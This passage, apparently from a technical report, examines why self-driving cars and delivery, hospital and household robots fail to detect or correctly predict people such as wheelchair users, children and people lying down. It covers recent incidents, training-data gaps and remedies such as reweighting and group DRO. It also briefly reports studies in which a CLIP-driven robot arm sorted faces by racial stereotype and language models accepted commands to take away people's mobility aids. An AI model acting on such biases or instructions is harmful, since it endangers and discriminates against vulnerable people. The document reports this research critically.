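Normally only the company can do this work, and regulators have not demanded it. During the first school-bus investigation, NHTSA sent Waymo twelve numbered requests in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for video of each incident, the car's planned paths, the movements the car had predicted for others, relevant design changes since March 2020, and Waymo's assessment of the causes. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how Waymo detects and classifies them. It did not ask what the training data contained.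 However, the letter defines the system under investigation as including data on or off the vehicle, so the request about design changes, read broadly, might cover a change of training data.

The public might not see the answer, because Waymo could claim confidential treatment for business information and supply a redacted version for publication. Recall notices contain even less information. The field headed "Description of the cause" is blank in all three of Waymo's notices, although the school-bus notice explains the defect elsewhere. The regulator can judge whether a defect is dangerous and whether a remedy works without tracing the fault to the recordings.

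Companies have reasons to keep training data private. It is valuable to competitors, it shows identifiable people, and an admission that it lacked children or school buses could help someone suing them. The risk of lawsuits should be less of a reason to withhold the data from National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators, because federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the investigators what they called a comprehensive dataset. It covered the preparations for the trip and about 39 minutes of driving, but not the recordings used to train the software.

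## Robots on pavements, in hospitals and in homes

The delivery robots that Avride supplies to Uber Eats travel at about 5 mph (8 km/h), according to FOX 29 Philadelphia's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*. A machine that slow can stop within a couple of metres, so a late detection matters less than it does in a car. But the robot passes within arm's reach of people, on pavements without lanes and mostly without signals. Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians and requires them to give way to people on foot and cyclists, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. A robot can only give way reliably if it forecasts their paths correctly.

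A robot's own presence can distort its recordings. *Robots Among Us*, an observational study of pavement robots, found that people tended to walk around the machines or change direction to avoid them. A model that predicts pedestrians' movements could learn from such encounters that anyone on a collision course will step aside. That prediction would fail for a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, or for a blind person who does not know the robot is there. As with the crossing predictors that relied on the recorded driver's braking, the robot would keep going on the assumption that the other person will avoid the collision.

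### Delivery robots and the people they meet

On 12 September 2025 a robot operated by Serve Robotics collided with a mobility scooter in West Hollywood. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a video by the rider, Mark Chaney, in which the robot repeatedly swerves into his path and then brakes suddenly. Chaney said that it also backed into him, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve said the robot had come to a full stop "after attempting to cede the right of way", according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Serve also denied that the robot had reversed and blamed an error in predicting the pedestrian's intent, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision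 With Man Using Mobility Scooter*.

If that summary is right, the robot detected Chaney but failed to predict where the scooter would go. Stopping, the usual safe response, then helped to cause the collision. A scooter at 6 km/h covers 1.7 metres during a one-second reaction time, so its rider will hit a robot that stops suddenly a metre ahead. A prediction model trained mostly on people walking might well misjudge a scooter, but nobody outside Serve knows how many scooter users were in the robot's training data.

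In an earlier case, the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship Technologies' robots after a student said one had trapped her wheelchair in a kerb ramp. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the robots apparently waited in the ramps before crossing. Better data about people would not have prevented this conflict, because a robot that detected every wheelchair user could still block them if its planner made it wait in the ramp.

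A stationary robot can obstruct other people too. In CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026), a West Hollywood resident with poor balance described being unable to get around a robot stuck on her steep street. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that several robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago pavement in September 2026.

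The worst injuries in recent reports involve the speed of other vehicles rather than the robot's. A cyclist in Jersey City says that an Avride robot cut in front of him in October 2025 and that he went over his handlebars, breaking his collarbone and getting a concussion. Avride acknowledged the incident but would not discuss details because of legal proceedings, according to 이 (2026) in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절*, a Korean newspaper report. In Estonia, a delivery robot entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

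None of these reports traces the failure to training data. They also don't show how often such failures happen, because people tend to film and publish the unusual ones. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* analysed 117 TikTok videos of encounters. Such a collection can still help engineers list situations to test.

Developers often call unusual situations "edge cases", as in the title of GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. About 100 robots operate in Chicago. If each made ten trips a day and passed 50 people per trip, and 0.2% of those people used wheelchairs, the fleet would encounter wheelchair users 100 times a day. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to treating disabled people as edge cases because this gives developers a reason to leave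 them out of the main design.

### Kerb ramps and errors that fit no group

Wheelchair users need kerb ramps to cross streets, and delivery robots use them too. In *Outlier bias*, Shiloh Deitz, a researcher at Rutgers University, used two machine-learning models to produce data on kerb ramps in nine American urban areas. The better model was 88% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied between contexts, and only some of that variation was predictable.

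Deitz uses the term "outlier bias" for unpredictable errors. A model may get a ramp wrong because of an unusual combination of circumstances, such as when a worn ramp at an odd angle is half covered by leaves and sits beside a driveway that looks much like a ramp. The labels have no category for such ramps, and a developer would not know which extra examples to collect. Most research on bias looks instead for systematic errors, such as a higher miss rate for children, which a tester can find by comparing scores across groups.

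Such errors matter to someone planning a journey. A trip that crosses three streets needs six ramps. If the model had an independent 88% chance of being right about each ramp, it would have only a 46% chance of being right about all six. As with the crossing predictors, a program that gave the same answer every time might score nearly as well as the model.

Her proposed remedy is for people to examine individual errors and describe them in detail, work she calls slow, tedious and subjective. If the model classified 10,000 corners with 88% accuracy, describing the 1,200 errors would take 200 hours at ten minutes each. That is practical for a map, but much less so for a robot that classifies thousands of objects an hour. The descriptions could still be valuable, because an error that seems to fit no group may belong to one that nobody has noticed. For example, the errors of the detector that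 had trouble with people in yellow clothing would have looked random until someone considered the colour.

*RampNet* (2025) attributes the continuing difficulty of detecting ramps to a scarcity of data. The labels that exist can also be incomplete. Volunteers for Project Sidewalk, an earlier effort, marked ramps in street-level photographs but did not have to mark every ramp in each one. Unmarked ramps can mislead a detector just as unlabelled pedestrians can.

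### Mobility aids in a hospital

Hospitals contain many more people with walking aids than most streets do, but datasets recorded there are small. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) built a system to distinguish people walking unaided, in wheelchairs, in wheelchairs with someone pushing, on crutches and with walking frames. They collected more than 17,000 images at an engineering faculty in Freiburg and a hospital in Frankfurt. Their camera took 15 images a second, so that many consecutive images would cover about 19 minutes.

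To protect patients' privacy, the system uses only depth, the distance from the camera to each point. This also prevents it from learning a rule about the colour of people's clothes, although depth images contain less information than colour ones. The software removes the floor, groups the remaining points into clusters and places boxes of five fixed shapes over each cluster. A neural network classifies the contents of the boxes, and a filter combines these classifications over time.

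Average precision across the five classes was 65.0 out of 100, but it ranged from 39.5 for the worst class to 89.6 for the best. The network classified 31.7% of people using walking frames and 23.8% of people on crutches as ordinary pedestrians. It classified another 26.8% of people on crutches as people pushing a wheelchair.

In these errors, the robot detects a person but assigns them to the wrong category. The errors would not necessarily cause a collision, but they matter for a robot that guides visitors. In Vasquez and colleagues' trial, the robot led pedestrians to the stairs and people with mobility aids to a lift, and adjusted its speed to suit them. It set off only after four seconds had passed and its confidence in one category exceeded 90%.

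Waiting helps only if the errors vary from image to image. Suppose the network recognises a pedestrian correctly in 90% of images and mistakes a walking-frame user for a pedestrian in 31.7%. Each "pedestrian" result then multiplies the odds that the person is a pedestrian rather than a walking-frame user by 0.9/0.317, or about 2.8. Starting from even odds, three such results in a row raise the probability to 96% after a fifth of a second. If a woman's body hides her walking frame from the camera for the whole four seconds, the filter will keep raising the probability of the wrong answer.

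The robot made no such error in 13 runs, five with pedestrians and two with each of the other categories. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The eight successful runs with mobility aids are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The participants were members of the researchers' laboratory, and the trial took place at the faculty where the researchers had recorded part of the dataset. Participants who borrowed crutches may also have moved differently from patients who depend on them.

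### People lying down, crouching or partly hidden

A household robot regularly encounters people in postures that are rare on streets, including toddlers crawling, adults kneeling to clean and older people who have fallen. Adding more recordings of these postures to the training data may not be enough if the software's designers assumed that people would be upright.

In the hospital system, the box for a walking adult is 1.75 metres tall and 0.4 metres wide. The other boxes are wider, lower or both, but each is still at least nearly twice as tall as it is wide. Someone lying across the camera's view might be 1.75 metres wide and 0.35 metres high. At any scale, the overlap between such a person and any of these boxes is at most about 0.2. During training, Vasquez and colleagues counted every box with an overlap below 0.4 as background. Recordings of people lying in this position would therefore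 have trained the network to classify them as background. Engineers would have to add a low, wide box before such recordings could help.

A crouching person, perhaps a metre tall and 0.6 metres wide, overlaps one of the wheelchair boxes by about 0.69. The system might detect her but classify her as a wheelchair user. That error would be harmless if the robot only had to avoid her.

Moura argues that failures to recognise disabled people come from developers' decisions rather than from some people being harder to identify. The hospital robot's boxes fit that argument well, because designers chose their shapes. The argument fits less well with evidence that detectors have trouble with anyone who appears small in the image, and a person mostly hidden behind a bed is harder to detect whatever the designers intended.

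Vasquez and colleagues used a second set of recordings to test their system on partly hidden people. The network alone had a recall of 64.8%. Tracking people while they were out of sight raised it to 73.3%, so the system still failed on more than a quarter of the people in view. When another person blocked the view of someone on crutches, the estimated class gradually changed to "pedestrian". Precision fell noticeably at very short distances, where a robot has the least time to correct an error.

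Other researchers have tried to make the network less sensitive to such variation. *Robots Autonomously Detecting People* (2022) presents a method for mobile robots based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to produce similar internal features for different views of the same thing. In principle, the model can learn that a standing figure and one sitting on the floor are both people, but only if its training data includes recordings of people sitting down on the floor.

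### Robots that follow spoken or written commands

Some newer robots use large models pretrained on images and text from the web to interpret commands and choose actions. The web data probably includes many more examples of wheelchair users and people lying on floors than any hospital dataset. Experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such pretraining helps with conditions missing from a developer's own recordings. But web pages also associate people's appearance with their supposed character or occupation, and a robot can act on those associations.

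In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The arm had to sort blocks with photographs of faces on them, and one command was to pack "the criminal" in a box. Nothing in a photograph of a face identifies a criminal, so the arm should have done nothing. Instead, it chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. When asked for a doctor, it was less likely to choose women than men.

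*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), a later paper that Hundt co-wrote, reports that text-only language models accepted instructions for a robot to take away people's mobility aids. A robot would need to recognise a wheelchair to follow such an instruction, so better detection would not make it safer. The models in both papers now have successors, and neither paper measured whether a robot detects some people less reliably than others.

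An engineer could test a current robot for such associations by changing only the person, as when recolouring the coats in a driving clip. If the robot keeps a greater distance from a Black man than from a white man in the same clothes and posture, its model is using an irrelevant cue. The same test with a standing person and one on the floor would show whether pretraining had filled that gap. A robot could easily pass one test and fail the other, since a model can recognise a wheelchair user and still associate wheelchairs with something false.

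### When a slow robot's mistake is harmless

A contact sensor stops a robot after it has touched something. How far the robot then pushes depends on its speed *v* and its braking rate *a*:

distance after contact = *v*² / (2*a*)

A robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared travels about 2 centimetres after contact. A soft bumper can absorb that, so failing to detect an adult's foot usually does no harm. A delivery robot braking at the same rate from 8 km/h travels 1.2 metres, far enough to knock someone over, so it needs to detect people before it touches them.

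The robot's weight also matters. Humanoid Liability's *Sidewalk Delivery Robot Injuries*, a secondary source, cites crash tests in which a 60 kg robot at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children. It adds that a 45 kg robot at 7 km/h, with less than a third of the energy, is still a significant risk to elderly and disabled people. For someone with poor balance, the fall may do more damage than the impact. A lawsuit described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* alleges that a Starship robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant's lower leg in 2023, knocking her down and causing permanent injuries. The suit also names an unidentified remote operator, who may have steered the robot, so a detection error is only one possible explanation.

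A robot's low speed offers little protection when the other party is moving fast. If a robot travelling at 8 km/h takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, it stops in 1.9 metres. That takes 1.4 seconds, during which a cyclist at 20 km/h covers almost 8 metres. According to 이's report, Avride's website says its robots stop immediately for unexpected objects and never collide with people, but a stopped robot is still in the cyclist's way, and a cyclist who is already too close could still hit it.

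Sensors can also fail to detect objects other than people. In March 2026 a Serve robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reported that the panel shattered over the robot and that Serve said nobody was hurt. A contact sensor would have responded only after the robot hit the panel, and someone could have been sitting behind the glass.

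## Correcting the data and the training

Developers can reduce these failures by adding missing examples or by changing how they train on the examples they already have. New examples help most when a group rarely appears in the data. A different training method can also stop a model from relying on a spurious cue, but usually only if someone has identified that cue.

### Specifying coverage

A coverage specification lists the people, behaviours and conditions in the operating domain and sets a minimum number of examples for each. Some safety standards require this. Engineers should write the specification before they look at the dataset's labels, because a list based on the labels would omit whatever the labels omit. They then count the examples in the dataset and note any shortfalls.

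A minimum number of examples is much harder to reach for a combination of attributes than for a single attribute. If 0.2% of people use wheelchairs, 1% of encounters happen in fog, and the two are independent, a company would have to record about 5 million people to get 100 wheelchair users in fog by chance.

The specification also has to require a comparison of crossing rates between groups, such as the 74% for dark-clothed people and 26% for light-clothed people in the clothing-colour example, because separate minimums for clothing and for crossing will not expose a spurious rule.

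The specification covers only attributes that someone thought to list and that annotators can label, so a specification written before Koopman's team noticed the problem with yellow clothing would probably have left out yellow clothing.

### Searching recordings for rare examples

Fleets record far more than anyone can label, so developers need a way to choose. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, describe a method that they developed at Waymo. They first train a detector on a small labelled portion of the data and run it on the rest. For each object it detects, they extract its features, the list of numbers with which the detector represents the object internally. A second model estimates how common similar features are:

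rareness = −log(estimated density of objects with similar features)

Human labellers then label the rarest objects, software labels the others, and the researchers retrain the detector on everything.

The researchers distinguish rare objects from hard ones. More training examples can help the detector recognise an oddly shaped lorry, but not much with a car so well hidden that only a few lidar points land on it. Their second method therefore trains five copies of the detector, finds objects the copies disagree on, and keeps only those closer than 50 metres with more than 200 lidar points.

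They tested both methods on vehicles in Waymo's public dataset, treating vehicles over 7 metres long as rare. The detector started with labels for 10% of the clips, and each method could request labels for about 3% of the remaining vehicles. Large vehicles made up 2.6% of a random selection, 24.6% of the selection based on disagreement, and 30.6% of the selection based on density. Average precision on large vehicles rose from 43.6 out of 100 to about 57. When the researchers doubled the labelling budget to 6%, the detector did about as well as one trained on all the labels.

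Choosing the objects that the detector got wrong worked badly, even though the researchers used the true labels to find them. It left average precision on large vehicles at 34.1, apparently because many of the chosen objects were hard rather than rare.

This experiment does not show how well the search would find unusual pedestrians. The search ranks only objects that the detector has found, so a wheelchair user whom the detector misses entirely never reaches a labeller. The lidar filter could also make the search favour unusual adults over unusual children. A one-metre child returns only about a third as many laser points as an adult at the same distance, so a filter that keeps adults up to 20 metres away would exclude the child beyond about 12 metres.

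This search would also be unlikely to find a false association. A commuter in a light coat crossing a residential street looks ordinary, and only the combination of coat, street and crossing contradicts the rule.

### Searching the model's errors

Engineers can also start from the model's mistakes on labelled data. They group people with similar features and look for groups that the model misses unusually often. Someone then examines the images and tries to name what the people in each group share, such as crutches or a yellow jacket. This doesn't require attribute labels, but it does require a box around every person, because a miss can't be counted if nobody labelled the person.

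Small groups cause false alarms. If a detector misses 5% of all people, about 2.3% of groups of five will include two or more misses by chance. A search through 246 such groups would flag five or six of them, so engineers have to check each suspected weakness on new recordings. Many of the real clusters will consist of hard cases, such as distant people at night.

### Collecting or generating what is missing

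Once engineers know what is missing from the data, they can send cars to record it, stage it with volunteers, or generate it. A simulator supplies exact labels at no extra cost, but its images differ from real ones.

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang measured that difference in *Enriched Pedestrian Crossing Prediction Using Carla Synthetic Data* (2025). Many crossing predictors rely on other models to extract a pedestrian's pose and label the parts of the scene, and the researchers used synthetic images to train those models. They placed 48 simulated pedestrians at 36 locations and varied the weather and light. The pedestrians followed scripted paths, so the researchers still trained the crossing predictors on real recordings.

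The table shows average precision for three pose models, all tested on real photographs.

| Pose model | Trained on real images | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real | Both mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 72.3 | 51.2 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| YOLO-Pose | 74.7 | 52.4 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| RTMPose | 75.3 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 76.1 |

The models trained only on synthetic images scored between 86 and 90 on new synthetic images, more than 30 points higher than on real ones. Training on synthetic images and then on real ones clearly helped RTMPose but made the other two models slightly worse, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that every model improved. Extra synthetic images with unchanging weather and light helped little.

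When Azarmi and colleagues fed the improved pose and scene information to six crossing predictors, accuracy rose in every comparison, by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The abstract claims gains of 3.2%, 4.2% and 6.3% on three datasets, but the results table shows gains of 2.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points for the predictor whose final scores the abstract quotes. The smallest gain, on a set of 541 pedestrians, amounts to about two more pedestrians predicted correctly. The researchers do not report results by type of pedestrian, so the gains may not extend to children or wheelchair users.

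Newer systems generate video instead of drawing a scene from hand-built models. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes a system that starts from a real clip and keeps its road layout and the boxes around its road users. A language model rewrites the clip's description to change the weather or time of day, and a video model generates a matching scene. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to label the new clip.

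The table shows detection scores (0 to 100) on real test clips for models trained with and without an equal number of generated clips in each pass through the data.

| Test conditions | 2,000 real clips | With generated clips | 20,000 real clips | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Rain | 28.0 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 46.8 |
| Fog | 26.5 | 30.8 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
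| Night | 28.5 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 47.8 |

The generated clips helped in all these conditions, though they helped less in fog when there were more real clips. In a version with several cameras, the same mix improved the overall score by only 0.2 points and lowered the fog score by 0.3.

This system changes the surroundings but not the mix of people. If nobody in the original clips uses a wheelchair, its instructions don't add anyone who does. If people in the clips cross only at stations, they will also cross only at stations in the snowy versions it generates.

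Waymo (2026) announced a more flexible generator, the Waymo World Model, which produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can place road users in a scene, change their behaviour, or describe a new scene in words. One demonstration shows a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo published no measurement of how much the model improves detection or driving.

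A generator also learns from recordings. If nearly everyone in a wheelchair in its training videos moves forwards, it may produce unrealistic results when engineers ask for someone in a wheelchair moving backwards, so they still need real examples to test those results.

### Giving scarce groups more weight

Reweighting uses the existing data but makes errors on some examples count more. In the clothing-colour example, the engineers can give each clip this weight:

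weight = total clips / (number of groups × clips in this group)

| Group | Clips | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes, crossed | 3,700 | 0.68 | 2,500 |
| Dark clothes, did not cross | 1,300 | 1.92 | 2,500 |
| Light clothes, crossed | 1,300 | 1.92 | 2,500 |
| Light clothes, did not cross | 3,700 | 0.68 | 2,500 |

In the weighted data, half of each clothing group crosses, so colour contributes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the log-odds and no longer predicts crossing. In the new district, a model with the weaker pose cue would then miss 30% of the people who cross, down from 80%.

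*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to balance data. Engineers can cut every group to the size of the smallest, which here would discard 4,800 of the 10,000 clips. Or they can show the scarce examples more often during training, which on average has the same effect as weighting them.

The weights in the table work only if the model sees a cropped pedestrian and not the street. Once the engineers apply them, the share of people who cross at each place becomes:

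| Place | Dark clothes | Light clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 76% | 96% |
| Residential street | 4% | 24% |

In the original clips, clothing colour made no difference to how often people crossed in either place. The weights have created a new false association, and a model whose input includes the street could learn that people in light clothes are more likely to cross. Place also remains a strong cue.

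Balancing place against crossing avoids both problems. The engineers would give a weight of 0.56 to the people who crossed at the station or stayed put on the residential street, and a weight of 5 to everyone else. After weighting, half the people at each place cross, whatever they wear. But this method requires the engineers to realise that place is behind the association. It also gives 1,000 clips half the total weight, which reduces the dataset's statistical precision to about that of 3,600 equally weighted clips.

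Giving a few examples large weights can lead a network to memorise them, which is a form of overfitting. To balance the four combinations in Waterbirds, engineers would have to weight each of the 56 images in the smallest group about 62 times as heavily as an image in the largest. Once a network has memorised the 56, its errors on them are near zero, so even large weights have little further effect on training.

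### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error with the error on whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues tested it with this objective:

choose the model that minimises max(average error on group 1, average error on group 2, …, average error on group *m*)

The training program increases a group's weight while the model's error on that group is high, so the developer does not have to set fixed weights. The developer must know which group each training example belongs to, but the finished model does not need that information.

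Memorisation weakens group DRO too. With ordinary settings, the method raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% in CelebA. It worked much better with a strong penalty on large network weights, which made memorising harder. Accuracy on the worst group was then 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, whereas networks trained on the average error with the same penalty reached only 21.3% and 37.8%. On CelebA, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%.

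Street scenes pose a problem that is mostly absent from the bird photographs. Distant people at night may have the highest error because the images contain too little information, however the model is trained. The objective would then concentrate on them, and errors on children by day could rise without raising the highest error. Engineers would first need to separate hard groups from those that are scarce in the data, as Jiang and colleagues did for vehicles.

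### Retraining only the last layer

A typical image classifier computes a set of features from the image, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them, much like the log-odds sum for coat and pose. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the fault lies in the features or in these weights. They trained a network on Waterbirds and tested it on the birds on a plain grey background. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the network had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

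As a remedy, they keep the features and train a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. This takes minutes. The table compares this method with others by accuracy on the group where each method is least accurate.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out examples, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
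| Cutting groups to equal size | All examples | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All examples | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Just Train Twice uses a first model to identify difficult training examples, then gives them more weight when training a second model. Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO and used far fewer group labels, although its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

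Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer didn't help when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. Earlier researchers had found that it did, which would have made group labels unnecessary. In Hill and colleagues' tests, the gains came mainly from a better balance of groups, so someone still has to label the groups or find a workable substitute.

The method also fails if the network never learned the useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues could not reliably recover the harder cue when the easy one was much simpler and perfectly correlated with the label. If nobody in light clothes ever crossed in the training clips, a forecaster might have learned almost nothing about a lifted foot. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded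 that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. None of these experiments with group DRO or last-layer retraining used driving data.

### Changing one attribute and comparing outputs

After applying any remedy, engineers need to check whether the model still uses the cue. In a counterfactual test, they change one attribute of a recorded or simulated person, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. In the clothing-colour example with the better pose cue, recolouring a coat from dark to light would lower the estimated chance of crossing from 92% to 58% before reweighting, but should barely change it after successful reweighting.

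Editing an image can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the attribute being tested. Engineers therefore need a control, such as using the same software to recolour a pedestrian's coat in another shade of the same colour. If changing the coat from dark to light alters 12% of the car's braking decisions and the control alters 10%, colour accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

Clothing is the easiest attribute to test. Skin tone is harder because engineers have to keep the lighting consistent when they change it, and for a distant pedestrian they may alter only a few pixels. Mobility aids are harder still, because adding a wheelchair also changes someone's height, posture and movement. A detector should find the person with or without the wheelchair, but a forecaster can reasonably predict different movements. For example, a wheelchair user is less likely to enter the road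 at a high kerb than at a ramp. Engineers therefore have to compare each forecast with what real people do.

A model can pass the test for coat colour and still rely on another feature, such as hats. The test also shows only that the model gives the same result for two versions of a person, so a detector that misses a woman both when she is walking and when she is in a wheelchair would pass. Engineers therefore have to check the miss rate as well.

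### Whether more data is enough

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* gives some support for recording more real data instead of doing most of this work. Using ten times as many real clips raised the overall detection score by 16 points and the score in fog by 15. The overall gain was about four times the gain from adding generated clips to the smaller set.

But large gaps can remain. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained on every label scored 90.0 on regular vehicles and 60.2 on large ones, perhaps partly because large vehicles are harder to box accurately. Still, a detector trained on about a sixth of the labels did equally well on both kinds of vehicle, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

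Whether more varied recordings help to correct a spurious rule depends on where the association behind it comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces associations that arise in data collection to selection bias, where the recordings are not a random sample of the world. More varied recordings can weaken a rule based on such an association, as the clips from a third district did in the clothing-colour example, but they cannot remove an association that exists in the world. If commuters in most cities wear dark coats and cross outside stations, recordings from a thousand cities will contain that association.

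More data is therefore a reasonable first remedy when examples are scarce, but a poor one when the detector has learned false associations. None of these experiments measured how much it helps a particular group of pedestrians. A company with a large fleet could find out by training the same detector on 1%, 10% and 100% of its recordings and plotting the miss rate for each group. If the curve for wheelchair users levels off well above the curve for everyone else, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to close the gap.

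## Safeguards in operation, and what standards and law require

Every set of recordings leaves something out, so developers add safeguards that are supposed to work even when a trained model is wrong. These safeguards help most when the model's confidence is low. But a model that has learned a spurious rule often has high confidence, and each safeguard has a step that can fail as a result.

### Registering an obstacle without classifying it

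Software can use lidar measurements to mark a patch of road as occupied without identifying what occupies it. A common method divides the area around the car into small cells, removes the lidar points that belong to the road surface, and marks every cell where points remain. Radar adds the object's speed. The system then treats a woman in a wheelchair as an obstacle even if the detector was not trained to recognize wheelchairs.

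Engineers still have to filter out noise, and their filters can remove people. Suppose the laser beams are 0.2° apart. At 50 metres they land about 17 centimetres apart, so a child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide returns about ten points. If the software discards clusters of fewer than 15 points to avoid braking for spray, it first detects the child at about 40 metres. That is enough distance to stop from 40 km/h but not from 100 km/h. Many radar systems also filter out stationary objects, because signs and parked cars produce so many detections.

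A spurious rule can defeat this safeguard at the forecasting step. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian in good time but predicted that she would stay still whenever it classed her as an unknown object. If a forecasting model relies on a woman's coat and wrongly predicts that she will stay at the kerb, the lidar will correctly detect her as an obstacle outside the car's path, and the car will not slow until she steps out. The safeguard therefore protects people better against missed detections than against wrong forecasts. Developers have published little about how many otherwise missed pedestrians it detects.

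### Planning for every possible movement

A planner can disregard the forecast and work out everywhere a person could physically get to. Suppose a man stands 2 metres from the car's path and can run at 3 metres per second. He could be in the path in 0.67 seconds. To be certain of not hitting him with its front, the car must at every moment either have room to stop or be able to pass him within that time. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, its speed has to satisfy:

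0.3 + speed / (2 × 7) ≤ 0.67

The limit is about 18 km/h. If the man stands 4 metres away, it rises to 52 km/h.

A car that obeyed this rule would have to drive very slowly along most shopping streets, so planners usually leave out movements that are possible but unlikely. The software may use a spurious rule to decide which movements are unlikely. If it rules out backward movement for wheelchair users because almost everyone in the recordings moved forwards, the planner will ignore the path that Treviranus's friend takes. Misclassification can also make the planner ignore a person's possible paths, since software that mistakes a person for a post will assume they can't move.

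Driving systems can depend heavily on other road users moving as expected. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment called AdvSim, in which a program altered the movements of other vehicles in recorded scenes to make driving as difficult as possible for an end-to-end system. Collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the altered scenes reduced the collision rate to 17.7%, which is still far higher than it would be in normal traffic because the program had searched for dangerous cases.

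### Detecting unfamiliar input

Software can also compare sensor input with the training examples and raise an alarm when it finds nothing similar. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest example. Others estimate how common such input is, as Jiang and colleagues did when they searched recordings for rare vehicles.

Software that detects unfamiliar inputs normally compares them with the training data using the network's own internal features, and a network learns only the features it needs for its task. In an experiment that Dietterich reports, researchers trained an image network on six classes of object and then showed it four new ones. The network's features separated most of the new images from the known classes, but many were mixed in with those classes, and the software could not tell that they were new. Dietterich expects pretraining on much broader data to help, but he writes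 that no method can guarantee that it will detect everything new.

False alarms limit what the car can do with a warning. Suppose the software flags 90% of unfamiliar people and 1% of familiar ones, and one person in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The car will get about 111 false alarms for every true one. It cannot stop for every alarm, but it could slow down a little.

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs may not protect the people a spurious rule harms, because the training data may already include people like them. In the clothing-colour example, 400 of the training clips show someone in light clothes crossing the residential street. Another such person would not trigger the alarm, and the model would still predict that she will stay on the pavement.

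### Slowing down and asking for help

A planner can slow the car whenever a forecast is uncertain. In the clothing-colour example with the weaker pose cue, the model estimates a 45% chance that a person in a light coat will cross when she is about to do so, and a planner that slows for anything above 30% will slow for her. But if simplicity bias led the model to give colour twice the justified weight, its estimate would fall to 22% and the car would keep its speed. Engineers can train several copies of the model and slow the car when their forecasts differ, but copies trained on the same clips may all have learned the same rule.

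Remote assistance allows a car to request help from a person. Koopman lists four requirements: the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the company must keep the assistant's own mistakes rare. He considers the first far from solved because learned models tend to be over-confident in unusual situations. For example, a car would not request help with a pedestrian if its model predicted with high confidence that she would wait.

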